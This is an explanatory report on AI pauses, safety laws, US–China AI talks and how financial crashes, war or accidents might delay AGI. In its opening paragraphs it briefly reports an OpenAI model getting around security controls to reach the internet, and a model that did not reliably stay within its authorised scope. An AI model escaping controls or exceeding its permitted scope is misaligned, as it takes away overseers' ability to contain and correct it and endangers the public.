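AI companies slowed down several times in 2026, but only for weeks or months. In August, OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks after finding that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking (Rodriguez, 2026, *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*). Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

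In September an OpenAI model got around security controls and reached the internet. The company paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in tests, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). OpenAI had released Astra 6.2 by late November, according to Zvi.

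On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would postpone pre-training its next model from November to January, and longer if its security had not improved enough by then. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continues. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

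The AI Futures Project has modelled how much time these measures would buy. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the median results:

| Measure | Delay to a superhuman AI researcher | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait, from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

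The six-week postponement would delay dangerous abilities by only two or three days because research continues in the meantime, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay. A waiting period has a larger effect because it can apply to every new AI model. But moving white-collar automation from 2028 to 2046 would take about fifty times the delay he expects from a 60–90-day wait.

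Competition makes longer voluntary pauses unlikely. Rodriguez points out that a company that holds back loses customers, investors and researchers to its rivals. Rodriguez also notes that since 2025, OpenAI's safety rules have allowed it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards. The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* reports that Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If he is right, a company that stopped alone for a year would fall behind, and somebody else would build AGI.

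### Laws and bans

Companies have therefore asked governments to slow everyone down together. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July statement from 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, asked the United States to support an international effort to develop ways to pace automated AI research. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) said that companies must slow how fast they improve their models. It proposed independent evaluators inside each company, coordination between companies and governments in democratic countries, and talks with China.

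In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build it first. But he wants American law to let the government block the training or release of models that pose an unacceptable risk. Hours after the essay came out, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limits on how far a superintelligence's abilities could exceed those of people, with new safeguards before each step.

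Other people want much more. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, has called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Lifland also wants an immediate pause, followed by negotiations with China. Erdil told Patel that it was too early for a pause. Democratic victories in the November midterms have made safety laws more likely, but President Trump opposes anything that would "control or stifle" superintelligence, and he can veto bills until January 2029.

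A ban would have to cover research as well as chips to last for decades. If algorithms keep tripling in efficiency every year, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train when the ban begins would take about two chips ten years later. A ban would probably slow research too, but even if efficiency grew only 1.5-fold a year, the model would then take about 1,700 chips, few enough to hide in an ordinary building. Inspection would be easier in the first few years, while dangerous models still needed enormous data centres.

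Theft shortens the time that one country can safely wait. A government that stole a leading model would catch up without paying to train it, which is one reason Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated computers. The thief would still need chips to go further. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* that China is probably many years behind in making chips, though he was defending US export limits at the time.

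Even a successful ban on more powerful AI would leave today's models in use. Firms could keep finding new tasks for them, so the ban would protect jobs only if those models turned out to have modest effects.

### Talks between the United States and China

Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower development. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he expects such a long slowdown would need an agreement between the two countries.

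The talks between the U.S. and China so far are about safety and communication. In September, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Before the two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said the countries would exchange methods for testing models and set up a direct channel to warn each other of serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

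BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) reports that the two countries' leaders agreed in Shenzhen on minimum safety measures. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in all major military decisions, but VOA found no mention of this in any written statement. None of these measures would limit how capable either country's AI becomes. Three days before the meeting, the United States had tightened its restrictions on chips for China. The leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

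An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks slowing AI could be harder than negotiating the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War. Some of those treaties have lasted, however. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970, and only nine countries have nuclear weapons today. An AI treaty could last as long if rival governments came to fear superintelligence more than each other. But AI becomes three times easier to develop every year, unlike enriched uranium, and each side would suspect the other of cheating.

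### Crashes, wars and accidents

A financial crash could turn a short pause into a long one. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, a post on the forum LessWrong, wolajacy (2026) argues that AI progress depends on the momentum of investment, and that if a pause broke that momentum, investors would leave and progress would slow to the rate at which chips improve. In November, according to Zvi, markets fell so far after Nvidia's chief executive resigned over a scandal that Trump stepped in to reinstate him. But investors do not treat every delay as a disaster, since Anthropic's shares rose by more than 10% on the day it announced its six-week delay.

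Past stock market crashes suggest that a crash in AI shares would delay AI by years rather than decades. The Nasdaq share index took fifteen years to regain its peak of March 2000, but internet use grew throughout. The data centres would still exist after an AI crash, and other companies could buy them cheaply.

A war over Taiwan would do more damage, because the island makes most of the world's leading-edge chips. A replacement factory takes four to five years to build, and replacing many at once, without Taiwan's engineers, might take ten. Companies would still have the chips they had already bought, and governments at war would want AI more than before. Smaller conflicts matter less. Epoch AI found in April that a long closure of the Strait of Hormuz could slow the building of data centres but probably would not derail it (*Our latest work*).

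A ten-year delay would push AGI past 2046 if it would otherwise have arrived in 2038, but not if it would have arrived in 2030. War and financial trouble therefore support the sceptic's case mainly if AGI was going to be late anyway. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders needed a shorter delay, because their deadline was 2043.

A serious accident is the most likely cause of a ban lasting decades. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant killed nobody, yet American regulators approved no new reactors for construction after it until 2012. But rising costs had already cut orders before the accident, and France kept building reactors through the 1980s. Power companies could also turn to coal and gas, whereas a country that gave up advanced AI might have no substitute if its rival kept going. The break-in at Hugging Face, which did little lasting damage, led to pauses lasting weeks.

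A larger accident might persuade governments to stop AI development, but it could also be the disruption that the sceptic says will not happen. Christiano told his audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them. An accident would support the sceptic only if it frightened both the American and Chinese governments into a ban that held for nearly two decades, while doing damage that societies could absorb. An accident that killed ten thousand people might do that, but one that killed 80 million, about 1% of humanity, would prove the sceptic wrong even if nobody ever trained another model.
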